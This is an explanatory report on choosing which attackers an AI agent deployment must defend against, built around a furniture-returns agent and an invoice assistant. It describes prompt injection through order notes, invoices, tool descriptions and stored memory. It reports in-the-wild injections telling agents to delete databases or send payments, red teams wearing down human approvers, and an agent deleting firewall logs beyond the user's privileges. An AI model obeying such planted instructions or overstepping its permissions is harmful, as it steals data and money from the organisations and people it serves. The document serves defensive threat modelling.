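# Choosing which attackers an AI agent deployment must defend against

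## What it means to put an attacker in scope

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payments. Organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to protect them against everyone who might misuse them, so a security team has to decide which types of attacker to defend against before it builds or tests any defence. An attacker type is in scope when the deployment must withstand it and the team tests the defences against it. If a type is out of scope, the organisation has chosen not to pay for stopping its attacks and will bear the loss if they occur.

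Choosing which attackers to defend against is part of threat modelling. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, defines threat modelling as developing and applying a representation of adversarial threats, which it divides into sources, scenarios and specific events. Choosing attackers means choosing sources. The team chooses among adversary archetypes, which are types of attacker described by access, goal, skill, resources and persistence. "Fraudsters who can open customer accounts" is an archetype, while a particular gang known to the police is not.

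### How text becomes action

Well-built conventional software keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types "refund everything" into the comment field of an online shop, the shop only stores the text as a comment. A language model has no such separation. The program around it combines the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents fetched for the task and tool outputs into a single stream of text, and the model generates its next output from all of it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes the weakness both to this single stream and to training, because developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which makes them easier to manipulate.

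Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. The attacker never has to message the agent, and the user whose request led the agent to the text may be innocent.

A successful injection makes a plain chatbot produce bad text, but it can also make an agent with tools take harmful actions. The model outputs a request that names a tool and its settings, for example a refund of £180 on a certain order. The surrounding program passes the request to the payment system under the agent's own credentials. Because the request is valid and comes from an authorised account, the payment system pays, without anyone having stolen a password or broken into a server. The system's reply is then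 added to the text the model is working from, and the agent carries on. Agents can also store information between sessions and set off further automated work, so, as Microsoft points out, failures can compound quickly across components.

### Four archetypes and one returns agent

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to handle returns. Customers message it through a chat window. The agent looks up orders, reads the notes that customers and warehouse staff attach to them, uses a courier's tracking tool to locate parcels, and issues refunds of up to £200. Three employees can edit its instructions.

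An opportunistic consumer-facing attacker is a member of the public who tries simple tricks on any agent they can reach, for money, advantage or amusement. They paste in a sentence that worked on another shop's agent, and move on if it fails.

A targeted external attacker is an outsider who has chosen to attack this organisation in particular and will put effort into it. Such a person might buy a cheap lamp, write instructions to the agent in the order note, and try again the next day with better wording.

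A malicious vendor attacks through the model, tool, plug-in, data or service it supplies. The courier, for example, could release an update that makes its tracking tool add a hidden instruction to every reply. If a criminal takes over an honest courier's systems, the courier is a compromised vendor, and the same attack can come through its tool even though the courier meant no harm.

An insider is an employee or contractor who deliberately misuses legitimate access. One of the three people who can edit the agent's instructions might add a line approving every return from a friend's address. This attack needs no injection, since the agent is following its official instructions.

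Suppose the shop now buys a filter that screens customers' chat messages for known injection phrases. The table sets it beside three other defences.

| Defence | Opportunistic customer | Targeted external attacker | Malicious vendor | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on chat messages | Stops common tricks | Little use once the attacker turns to order notes | None | None |
| Review of each update to the tracking tool | None | None | Can catch an altered tool | None |
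| Second person approves changes to the agent's instructions | None | None | None | Stops an insider acting alone |
| £200 limit enforced in the payment system | Caps each loss | Caps each loss, but the attacker can repeat | Caps refunds, does not protect customer data | Caps each loss, unless the insider can change the limit |

The filter doesn't check the tracking tool's replies, so it does nothing about an altered tool, however well it works against customers. A team that tests the agent only by typing hostile messages into the chat window would report good results but learn nothing about attacks involving the courier or the staff. The refund limit, by contrast, restricts what the agent can do no matter who has misled it, though its value still depends on the attacker.

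None of the archetypes covers an agent that goes wrong on its own. If the returns agent misreads an order number and refunds the wrong customer, or an employee mistypes an instruction, nobody has attacked the agent. Microsoft lists accidental misuse, such as users accepting incorrect output, as a separate matter for threat modelling. Bodeau and colleagues survey only adversaries but insist that risk management must consider other threats too. Errors need their own tests and frequency estimates. Counting them as attacks would make attackers seem more numerous than they are.

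### Intel's library of attackers

*Threat Modeling*, a handbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack (2014), collects several lists of attacker types. Robert Barnard's list, from a 1988 book on intrusion detection, describes four burglars, ranging from Derek, a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs, to Abdurrahman, who heads a cell of militants with weapons training and a small government's technical support. Between 1999 and 2003, three Microsoft employees sorted FBI data on cyber-attacks by motivation and skill and defined eight personas. Verizon, the telecoms company, drew three types from its own breach data: organised crime, state-affiliated groups and activists.

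The chip maker Intel defined attacker types more fully. In 2005 its security staff looked for existing definitions and found none detailed enough. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) reports that, as a result, colleagues meant different things by "spy" and "hacker", and the attackers with the most publicity drew a disproportionate share of the budget. ("Threat agent" is Intel's term for a person who may cause harm, not an AI agent.) Nearly two dozen senior specialists spent hundreds of hours developing a common set of definitions. Casey counts 22 archetypes in the library, although his tables name 21, and eight attributes define each one.

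Casey's worked example is the Mobster, who manages an organised crime group. The table below lists the Mobster's attribute values beside those of a version rewritten as a targeted external attacker on the returns agent. Intel added the attribute in the last row in 2015.

| Attribute | Intel's options | Mobster | Rewritten for the returns agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Hostile, non-hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
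| Access | Internal, external | External | No staff account, but can write to the agent through chat and order notes |
| Outcome | Theft, business advantage, damage, embarrassment, technical advantage | Theft | Refunds for goods never returned; customer records for resale |
| Limits | Code of conduct, law, minor crime, major crime | Major crime | Major crime (fraud) |
| Resources | Individual, club, contest, team, organisation, government | Organisation | Team, with money for test purchases and many customer accounts |
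| Skill | None, minimal, operational, adept | Adept | Adept: writes new injections and rehearses them on a similar model |
| Objective | Copy, destroy, injure, take, no fixed plan | Take | Take money, copy records |
| Visibility | Overt, covert, clandestine, no preference | Covert: the victim notices the attack but not who is behind it | Clandestine: refunds must look ordinary so that they can continue |
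| Motivation | Ten elements | Organisational gain, with dominance | Organisational gain; stops when refunds no longer cover the effort |

Most rows carry over with small changes, but access does not. In 2007, Intel classed each attacker as either inside or outside the company. If an AI agent reads text from outsiders, however, someone with no account on any internal system can influence what happens inside. A team therefore has to record which channels each attacker can use, where a channel is any route by which someone can put content before the agent or change its parts. The library also includes vendors, disgruntled employees and vandals, but none of its 21 attacker types is a customer. Casey expected individual projects to adapt and extend the definitions, and anyone deploying an agent that talks to the public would have to do so.

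He also "strongly" recommends that risk managers start from attributes and only then look for archetypes that match. People bring preconceptions to a name like "Mobster", and a team that picks from a list of names will tend to miss the less obvious entries. The advice suits agents well because a team can check who is able to change the text of a tool's reply. The answer may include a courier's subcontractor, whom nobody would have thought of as an attacker.

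Intel deliberately left motivation out of the original scheme because its staff believed that defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that using the library changed their minds. Motivation narrows the targets. Mobsters generally take what they can easily turn into cash, while people seeking notoriety ignore anything that won't bring attention. Motivation also affects persistence. A spy who acts from ideology may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal seeking fun attacks intensely and soon loses interest. Casey's ten elements of motivation are accident, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and unpredictability.

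Two customers could use the same trick on the returns agent, through the same chat window, for different reasons. One wants a free lamp and keeps quiet about it, while the other wants attention and posts a screenshot of the agent insulting the shop's furniture. The refund limit limits the shop's loss from the first customer but does nothing about the second.

Casey separates an organisation's motive from that of the individual who acts for it. The organisation's motive determines the target, but the individual's motive strongly influences the harmful act. An employee blackmailed by a gang, for example, acts out of fear, and Casey notes that coercion can subvert even staff who undergo regular security checks. Knowing the motive can also suggest non-technical remedies. Casey's example is counselling a disgruntled employee before the situation turns harmful.

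The library's benefit is less clear. Casey reported in 2007 that one manufacturing project cut its risk assessment time by an estimated 30 percent, and the 2015 paper claims a 60 percent saving in risk-management time. Both figures are Intel's own, and they measure how fast people reached agreement, so they do not show that people chose the right attackers.

### The case against starting from attackers

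Shostack has argued for years that most teams should start from something other than the attacker. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* (2008), written when he was responsible for threat modelling in Microsoft's secure-development programme, he grants that attacker-driven analysis works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and slow weapons programmes, but says it works less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. He explains in *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends blog, that most people do not know what matters to an attacker or how one approaches a problem, so the exercise invites guesswork. Written lists of attackers do not solve this. In the 2014 handbook, he describes how teams end up arguing over what an archetype can do, such as whether a terrorist might have access to a government laboratory, and warns that many such projects have failed.

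A vivid picture of an attacker can also mislead a team. *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives* (2014), on Shostack + Friends, describes how teams focus on the attackers they have read about and miss others, and how they keep expecting last year's methods after attackers have changed them.

Defenders also make a mistake when they dismiss an attack because they think nobody would bother. Malwarebytes' *Threat modeling* (2016), a post by a security software company, recalls that defenders used to think destructive malware was unrealistic because they couldn't see what an attacker would gain from it. They had assumed that attackers shared their motives, and such malware later appeared. A shop might make the same mistake by assuming that nobody would plant an attack in the order note on a cheap lamp.

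Shostack's alternative is to start from the system. In the handbook's second chapter, *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, he writes that a focus on software is usually the most appropriate strategy. The team draws the system, marks the boundaries where trust changes, and goes through each element with a checklist. Microsoft's checklist is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The method works well on the returns agent. The drawing shows text entering from the chat, the order notes, the tracking tool and the instruction file. When the team asks whether someone could tamper with the tracking tool, it finds the vendor's attack without having to imagine a dishonest courier.

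But the shop can't decide what to buy from the drawing alone. The drawing yields a list of possible attacks, each of which takes resources to prevent, and the shop still needs some idea of who would carry them out, how hard they would try and how often. Casey defends the library on the grounds that defensive resources are finite. Dan Pastor, a reader who otherwise praised Shostack's 2014 post, objected that an attacker who wants money will use different methods and target different assets than one with a political cause. Knowing the system also introduces a bias. John Kelsey, commenting on a 2008 Shostack + Friends post, observed that smart people who know their system usually like it and spend their time on reasons why it is secure. He thought the advice to think like an attacker was useful because it makes them look for reasons why an attack is possible.

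The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shostack distinguishes the question "What's your threat model?", which elicits requirements, from "Have you threat modeled that component?", which analyses a design, and says that at Microsoft the term almost always meant design analysis. Choosing who is in scope is a requirements question. He also accepts, in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, that defenders should pay attention to what real attackers do, and he advises teams that insist on starting from attackers to use a small, standard, written set. His objection still holds when evidence is lacking, because an archetype whose likelihood was estimated in a meeting is still a guess, even with nine attributes filled in. It becomes useful for spending decisions when the estimate is based on breach data, intelligence about active attackers and past incidents.

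### What comparisons of the methods found

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports the design and some of the results of a study by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The study tested three methods with more than 250 people, including novices, returning practitioners and professionals. STRIDE represented methods that analyse the system. Security Cards, a deck from the University of Washington, prompts open brainstorming about motives, resources, methods and human impact. "Persona non Grata", from DePaul University, centres on the attacker. The team describes an unwelcome person's motivations, goals and skills, then the ways that person could misuse the system. Mead's example is Mike, an embittered former contractor who releases sewage by sending radio commands to pumping stations. She modelled him on Vitek Boden, who was convicted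 over such an attack in Queensland, Australia.

Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two test systems, an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learned a second method and applied it to the other. The researchers compared the teams' findings with threats that professionals had identified. Their published comparison covers 13 teams for STRIDE, 23 for Security Cards and 17 for Persona non Grata.

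Teams using Security Cards found the most types of threat, but results differed substantially between teams. Results with STRIDE also varied greatly. Persona non Grata had the narrowest focus and the most consistent results. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and with some methods, no team found certain types.

These results support Shostack's worry that focusing on attackers narrows the view. They lend less support to his alternative, since the system-first method did not produce reliable coverage either. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied STRIDE with 57 master's students in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, and wrote that nobody had yet measured its cost and effectiveness, despite its popularity. The Software Engineering Institute's 2018 summary of twelve methods recommends none over another. The comparison is also of limited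 use here because neither test system was an AI agent, and the researchers counted threats found without checking whether a team went on to defend against the right attackers.

Mead's group responded by combining the methods. In the hybrid, people who use, build and secure the system first brainstorm with the cards about who might attack it and why. They are told not to exclude ideas that seem unlikely or illogical at this stage. For each route into the system, they ask whether one of their personas could use it, and add a persona if none could. They then remove the personas that are unlikely or have no realistic way in. Mead expects the hybrid to be more complete but does not report this as a finding. Still, the sequence guards against dismissing attackers too early, because the team lists everyone who could reach the system before debating whether they would attack it.

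## Listing who can reach the agent

The team first lists everyone who could attack the agent, without yet considering who would. It starts with the channels, which it can check, and then identifies the people who can use them, following Casey's advice to start from attributes.

### Three facts about each channel

People remember chat and email when they list the channels that reach an agent. *AGATE* (2026), a design for defending agents while they run, gives a longer list: prompts, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, files, memory and messages from other agents. A complete inventory also includes web pages, uploaded files and tool results, as well as the channels that change the agent itself, which are software packages, model updates and the configuration that holds its instructions and permissions.

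For every channel, the team records who can write to it, including both whoever composed the text and whoever delivered it. When an employee uploads a supplier's PDF, for example, the supplier counts as a writer. A tool needs more than one row because a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

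The team also records whether anything checks the writer's identity. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proposes that the channel a text arrives on should determine how much the system trusts it, whatever the text claims about itself. An email signed by the finance director would therefore get the same trust as any other email. The inventory should include only checks that software performs, such as a login or a verified sending domain. Even these identify an account and not the person using it, who may have stolen the password.

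Lastly, the team lists the actions and data that someone could reach through the channel, based on the agent's permissions rather than its stated purpose. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) considers an attacker who can write content but cannot alter any code. This attacker can still try to make the agent redirect a payout account, send a refund to the wrong destination or reveal a secret.

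The furniture shop's filter screened only chat messages, which is typical. *ChannelGuard* (2026) notes that most existing input defences check only the user's message. The paper tests checkpoints at several places in a system of cooperating agents, where the attacker can also use tool results, shared memory and the messages that agents send each other.

### An invoice assistant that only staff can use

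Suppose a building firm's accounts department uses an AI assistant. Only twelve members of staff can log in to it. The assistant reads every message sent to the firm's invoice mailbox, along with paper invoices that staff scan and upload. It compares the invoices with purchase orders on a shared drive and calls an outside vendor's tool to check bank details. The tool's replies include text that companies write about themselves in a business directory. The assistant can search and correct supplier records, reply to senders, and draft payments for staff to approve. It keeps notes between sessions.

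| Channel | Who can write to it | Identity check | What a writer could make the assistant do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 accounts staff | Company login | Draft a false payment, change a supplier's bank details, search records |
| Invoice mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | None | The same, and email records out |
| Uploaded scans | Whoever posted the paper invoice; staff who scan it | Login for the uploader, none for the author | The same |
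| Web pages | Nobody: the assistant has no browser | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Shared drive | 200 employees | Company login | Match a false invoice to an invented order |
| Stored memory | The assistant, from anything it has read | None for the original author | Reuse false bank details weeks later |
| Bank-check tool: description | The tool's vendor | Vendor's server certificate | Attach confidential invoices to its requests |
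| Bank-check tool: results | The vendor; any company in the directory | Certificate for the vendor, none for companies | Accept a false account, follow injected instructions |
| Software packages | Outside maintainers; the firm's developers | Package signature; company login | Run hostile code under its own credentials |
| Model updates | The model's provider | Provider's server certificate | Behave differently in every task |
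| Configuration | Three administrators | Company login | Skip checks, use new tools |

"Internal only" is true of the chat row, but outsiders can write, directly or indirectly, to seven of the eleven channels. Microsoft (2026), in a January post on checking an agent's actions as it runs, describes almost the same arrangement, in which a finance agent starts automatically when mail arrives at an invoice address and processes every message. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge base for sensitive information and mail it back.

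False payments stay in the inventory even if a member of staff approves every payment, because that safeguard relies heavily on the approver noticing a changed account number. Microsoft's AI red team, whose members attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful task into steps that each looked too minor to stop. The approval step therefore counts as a defence to test.

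The next table lists the same channels by archetype, for all four archetypes. The vendor column covers only those who provide the assistant's model, tools or packages. A timber merchant who sends a doctored invoice may be called a supplier, but he provides no part of the assistant, so he counts as a targeted external attacker.

| Channel | Opportunistic attacker | Targeted external attacker | Malicious or compromised vendor | Insider |
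|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | No | With a stolen login | No | Yes |
| Invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from a private address |
| Uploaded scans | Yes, by post | Yes, by post | No | Yes |
| Web pages | No | No | No | No |
| Shared drive | No | With a stolen login | No | Yes |
| Stored memory | Through email, post or the directory | Through email, post or the directory | Through tool results | Through chat or documents |
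| Tool description | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tool results | Through a directory entry | Through a directory entry | Yes | Through a directory entry |
| Software packages | No | With a stolen login | Yes | Developers |
| Model updates | No | No | Yes | No |
| Configuration | No | With a stolen login | No | Administrators |

Every column has entries, including the one for opportunists. Someone who sends a fake invoice containing a stock prompt injection to a thousand firms can reach this assistant as easily as they could reach a public chatbot.

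### Channels that teams overlook

In 2026, after twelve months of red-team work on deployed agents, Microsoft updated its April 2025 list of agent failure modes. Several of the seven additions concern channels that the first version covered in little detail. Plugin registries, prompt templates and tool descriptions can all carry instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can change what an agent does without touching program code. Material from early in a long session can bias later steps. Agents that operate a screen can read text too small for a person to see, or buttons outside the visible area. If the firm later let its assistant use the bank's website, everything displayed there would become a channel.

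Microsoft advises listing every deployed agent's plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions alongside its software. Microsoft's post describes frequencies only in words, such as "very high", based on professional testers' success. These descriptions are good evidence that the channels work, but not of how often criminals use them.

Stored memory is easy to leave off the list because outsiders don't appear to write to it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) shows how an outsider can do so through agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously under its owner's identity. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address, and the agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health-check from that email. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports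 to the attacker's address, and the system accepts the job because the request came from the owner. Maloyan and Namiot confirmed the main steps of this attack in the source code of one version, with scheduling switched on, but have not yet measured how often it succeeds.

At the building firm, an attacker's email in March could give new bank details for a supplier, and the assistant could use them when a clerk asks it to pay that supplier in May. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that no single session contains evidence of both halves of such an attack. The survey also cites MINJA, an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory using only queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2 percent. That rate covers only the planting, and an entry does harm only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Anyone who can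 talk to an agent with memory should still appear in the memory row. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the origin and author of every memory entry, which makes that row easier to fill in.

The people who write second-hand content are also easy to miss. The firm's inventory has an empty row for web pages, yet the bank-check tool brings in directory entries that any company can write. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, treats web pages, uploads and emails as hostile, unlike vetted collections with access control. The distinction is useful, but outsiders' text can still enter a vetted collection when staff save a supplier's contract to the shared drive, and an employee may plant something there on purpose. In another scenario from Microsoft's January post, an insider adds instructions to an internal document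 that he has permission to edit. The agent reads it, fetches a file that he cannot open, and tries to email him the contents.

An inventory also goes out of date when someone connects a new tool. In a June post on poisoned tool descriptions, Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance team adds an outside service to its invoice agent to validate bank details. The team's owner of the service approves it, but nobody reviews its security separately. A later update leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged but alters the description that the agent reads, which now includes an instruction to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the agent's next request, supposedly as a fraud check. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the service passes the summary to the attacker.

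That channel opened in two stages, first when the team connected the service and then when the vendor changed the description. The team could have caught the first stage by repeating the inventory before connecting anything new. It would have needed an alert on the vendor's changes to catch the second, because nobody at the firm had done anything that would prompt a new inventory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises treating any change to the deployed system as a new release for security purposes, which would cover both stages.

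### Describing each candidate

The table of channels gives each archetype's routes but little else. Chu describes an adversary on four dimensions:

- Position is external, semi-trusted principal (someone with legitimate but limited access) or supply-chain.
- Knowledge is black-box (the attacker sees only inputs and outputs), grey-box (also knows the architecture) or white-box (has full access, including the model's weights).
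- Goal is confidentiality, integrity or availability: extracting private data, altering the agent's behaviour or disrupting its operation.
- Persistence is one-shot or persistent, meaning a campaign over many sessions.

The candidates for the invoice assistant look like this.

| Candidate | Position | Knowledge | Goal | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist mailing fake invoices to many firms | External | Black-box | Integrity: a false payment | One-shot |
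| Fraudster posing as the timber merchant | External | Black-box, then grey-box as replies reveal the set-up | Integrity, perhaps confidentiality | Persistent |
| Vendor of the bank-check tool | Supply-chain | Grey-box | Confidentiality: unpaid invoices | Persistent |
| Accounts clerk | Semi-trusted principal | Grey-box | Integrity: a payment to a friend | Either |
| Administrator who edits the instructions | No value fits | Grey-box | Integrity: a check removed | Persistent |

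An attacker's entry in the knowledge column can change during an attack. Microsoft's testers often learned an agent's tools and internal rules by asking it, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on what they had learned. A team should not assume that an outsider will stay ignorant of the design.

Classifying attackers by position alone would group together some who need different defences. The opportunist and the fraudster are both external and differ only in knowledge and persistence. A customer with an account on a public chatbot and the accounts clerk would both be semi-trusted principals, but the clerk may also be able to edit the documents that the agent relies on.

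The administrator fits none of the positions. Chu describes the semi-trusted principal as a "malicious user", and an administrator has far more power than a user. The survey lists developers and operators among six classes of actor, and warns that a defence is unsound if it assumes all six are honest. But the position scale has no value for either, so a team that fills in only the four dimensions can easily leave out the employee who controls the configuration.

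*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) uses three profiles instead. Its external content attacker works only through material the agent takes in, such as web pages, tool replies and files. This profile covers the opportunist and the fraudster without distinguishing them, and leaves out a stranger who types into a public chat. Its supply chain attacker distributes malicious plugins or tampers with package collections and tools. This matches the vendor archetype, except that the paper's analysis treats the model's weights as trusted and so excludes a hostile model provider. The analysis also excludes social engineering that takes place outside the agent.

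The remaining profile, the malicious tenant, is an authorised user of a shared system who tries to break out of an isolated area to reach other people's data or run system commands. The accounts clerk doesn't fit this profile, because drafting payments is part of the job and requires no breakout. The other two profiles don't cover an employee who abuses the access the job requires either. Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw's settings let users switch off plugin signature checks and isolation, but they class this as misconfiguration. That is reasonable for a personal agent, because the owner who changes the settings is also the one harmed, but in a firm the person who changes them may be stealing from the employer.

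Other ways of sorting attacks also leave out insiders. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the one thing the adversary controls: the user's task, outside content, memory or an installed skill (an add-on that gives the agent new abilities). Its memory and skill attacks begin with the harmful text already in place, and the test doesn't cover how it got there. That suits an experiment on defences, but a team deciding which attackers to defend against needs to know whether an outsider or a colleague put it there. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies the STRIDE checklist to a healthcare system. It draws eight trust boundaries and treats data crossing them as a possible attack path, but assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. If the building firm drew one boundary around its accounts department, the clerk,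 the chat and the payment drafts would all be inside it, so this method would treat the flows between them as secure.

An insider may need no special access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, describes an agent that installs software updates across a company. An employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group. For each internal channel, the team should therefore compare what the agent can do with what the people using that channel could do without the agent.

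### When an archetype comes off the list

An attacker archetype can come off the list at this stage only if it has no channel to the agent or can't cause harm through any channel it has.

The building firm could try to remove the opportunist from the list by closing channels. It would have to accept invoices only from the verified domains of registered suppliers, stop uploading scans from unknown senders, and strip the directory text from the tool's replies. It would also have to clear or review the assistant's notes, which might still hold text from before the change. The table would then have no row for the opportunist. The team records the settings that make this true, because reopening the mailbox to everyone would put the opportunist back on the list. The fraudster stays on the list because he can still steal a login or break into a registered supplier's email.

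A test copy of the assistant illustrates the other reason. Suppose it reads the real mailbox but works on invented supplier records and has no connection to payments or outgoing mail. Anyone can send it an injection, but they gain nothing by doing so. The team must still check where the test copy's output goes. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, other agents gradually come to rely on one agent's outputs and trust its actions. If the live assistant imported the test copy's notes, an injection sent to the test copy could cause harm through the live assistant.

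A popular shortcut is to look for what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. This test is about data theft, so the team still has to go through the agent's actions one by one to find other harms. Blocking all external communication from the invoice assistant would protect the supplier records, but an attacker could still use untrusted content to make it draft a false payment.

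Listing who can reach the agent will rule out few archetypes. Somebody always controls the configuration, so an insider nearly always has a channel. The model and its software nearly always come from somebody else, so a supplier nearly always has one too. A targeted outsider has a route as long as there is a login worth stealing. Usually, a team can realistically shut out only the opportunist.

It is too early to remove anyone from the list for being unlikely. The team has looked up who can write to the shared drive, but it has not collected data on how often clerks steal. Likelihood also depends on the route, since an attack that takes one email will attract more attempts than one that first requires a break-in. Dropping an archetype early can also cause the team to miss a channel that another attacker could use. If the firm decided that its clerks were honest and crossed out the insider,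 it might never examine the shared drive, which the fraudster can reach with a stolen login.

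## What each type of attacker has done to deployed agents

An inventory of channels shows who could attack an agent, but the team also needs to know who has. Published reports vary in the evidence they offer. Some describe thefts from real organisations. Others describe hidden instructions on a live website, which show that somebody wanted to manipulate an agent, even if no agent obeyed them. Many describe demonstrations by researchers, which prove that a channel works but not that a criminal would choose to use it.

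### Opportunists on the open web

Opportunists want money, attention or amusement, and they target any agent that happens to encounter their attacks. They therefore place many of these attacks on public web pages, where researchers can count them.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes one such count. Google's staff searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for indirect prompt injections. They first looked for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's model Gemini then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them.

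Most of the genuine injections were not attempts to steal anything. Pranksters hid instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Some authors asked for extra context in summaries of their pages, which Google considers benign. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over competitors, in one case with an elaborate prompt that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Other site owners tried to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

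Google found only a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and the example it gives is a website author's experiment. Several sites carried commands to delete every file on a user's machine, but Google thought the example it gives was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive leaves out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login. Google has kept social media for a separate study.

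Google's method is also more likely to find crude attacks. Its first filter discards any attack that avoids the stock phrases, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording. The low sophistication it reports is therefore partly a result of how it searched. The scan also covers only web pages, so it provides very little evidence about what arrives in the building firm's invoice mailbox.

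*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own detections. The most common intent was to make an agent produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5 percent). The article doesn't give the total number these percentages are based on. It describes twelve cases.

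| Website | What the text told an agent to do | Unit 42's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post about accessibility settings | Print the word "cabbage" five million times | Low |
| A personal site | Rate the candidate "extremely qualified" | Medium |
| A spa | Write a positive review and leave out criticism | Medium |
| A running blog | Buy a pair of running shoes | High |
| Two sites with the same hidden text | Send $5,000 through PayPal | High |
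| A site with a hidden comment | Delete the database | Critical |

Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it can rarely see which attempts succeed. It therefore rates the instruction to delete a database as "critical", even though nothing shows that an agent connected to a database ever read it. Google saw similar text and attributed most of it to pranks and experiments. Unit 42 rated the damage a successful attack would cause, while Google also considered how likely success was. A team deciding which attackers to defend against needs to consider both damage and likelihood.

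Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using web-based injection. Most of them appear to make little effort. About 85 percent of the injections relied on social engineering, such as claiming to come from an administrator. More than a third were ordinary visible text, and three-quarters of the pages contained a single injection. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products that detect these pages and promotes them in the article.

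Forcepoint, another security company, ran its own search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Shared wording is weak evidence of a shared attacker, since unrelated websites can end up with the same text by installing the same plug-in.

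### Businesses and customers

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in readers' AI assistants. Many websites now have these buttons, which open the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps memories between sessions, the instruction can affect its answers weeks later. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including one security vendor and others in fields such as finance, health and law.

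Every prompt came from a real business. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised by their makers as a way to make a business more visible to AI models, so a company can start by installing a plug-in. How well it works is uncertain, because the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred when Microsoft tested them. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who signs a large contract based on a manipulated recommendation, but reports no real purchase made this way.

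Like the timber merchant with the doctored invoice, these companies are outsiders. They are also opportunists, because they target any assistant whose user happens to click, though that archetype usually brings to mind a bored or greedy individual. Intel's "limits" attribute helps to describe them, since a business that trades under its own name will probably plant a recommendation but not an instruction to steal.

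Microsoft's finding also affects the building firm's channel inventory, which recorded that only twelve members of staff could write to the assistant's chat. If the assistant accepts requests filled in by a link, anyone who can get a clerk to click such a link can also write to the chat, and the text arrives under the clerk's login.

When customers manipulate a service agent directly, the public rarely hears about it unless they boast. In December 2023, Chris Bakke posted screenshots of a Californian Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreeing to sell him a large car for one dollar and calling the offer legally binding. He had told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said, but he did not get the car. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, who was trying to trace a parcel, got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD switched off the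 part of the chatbot responsible.

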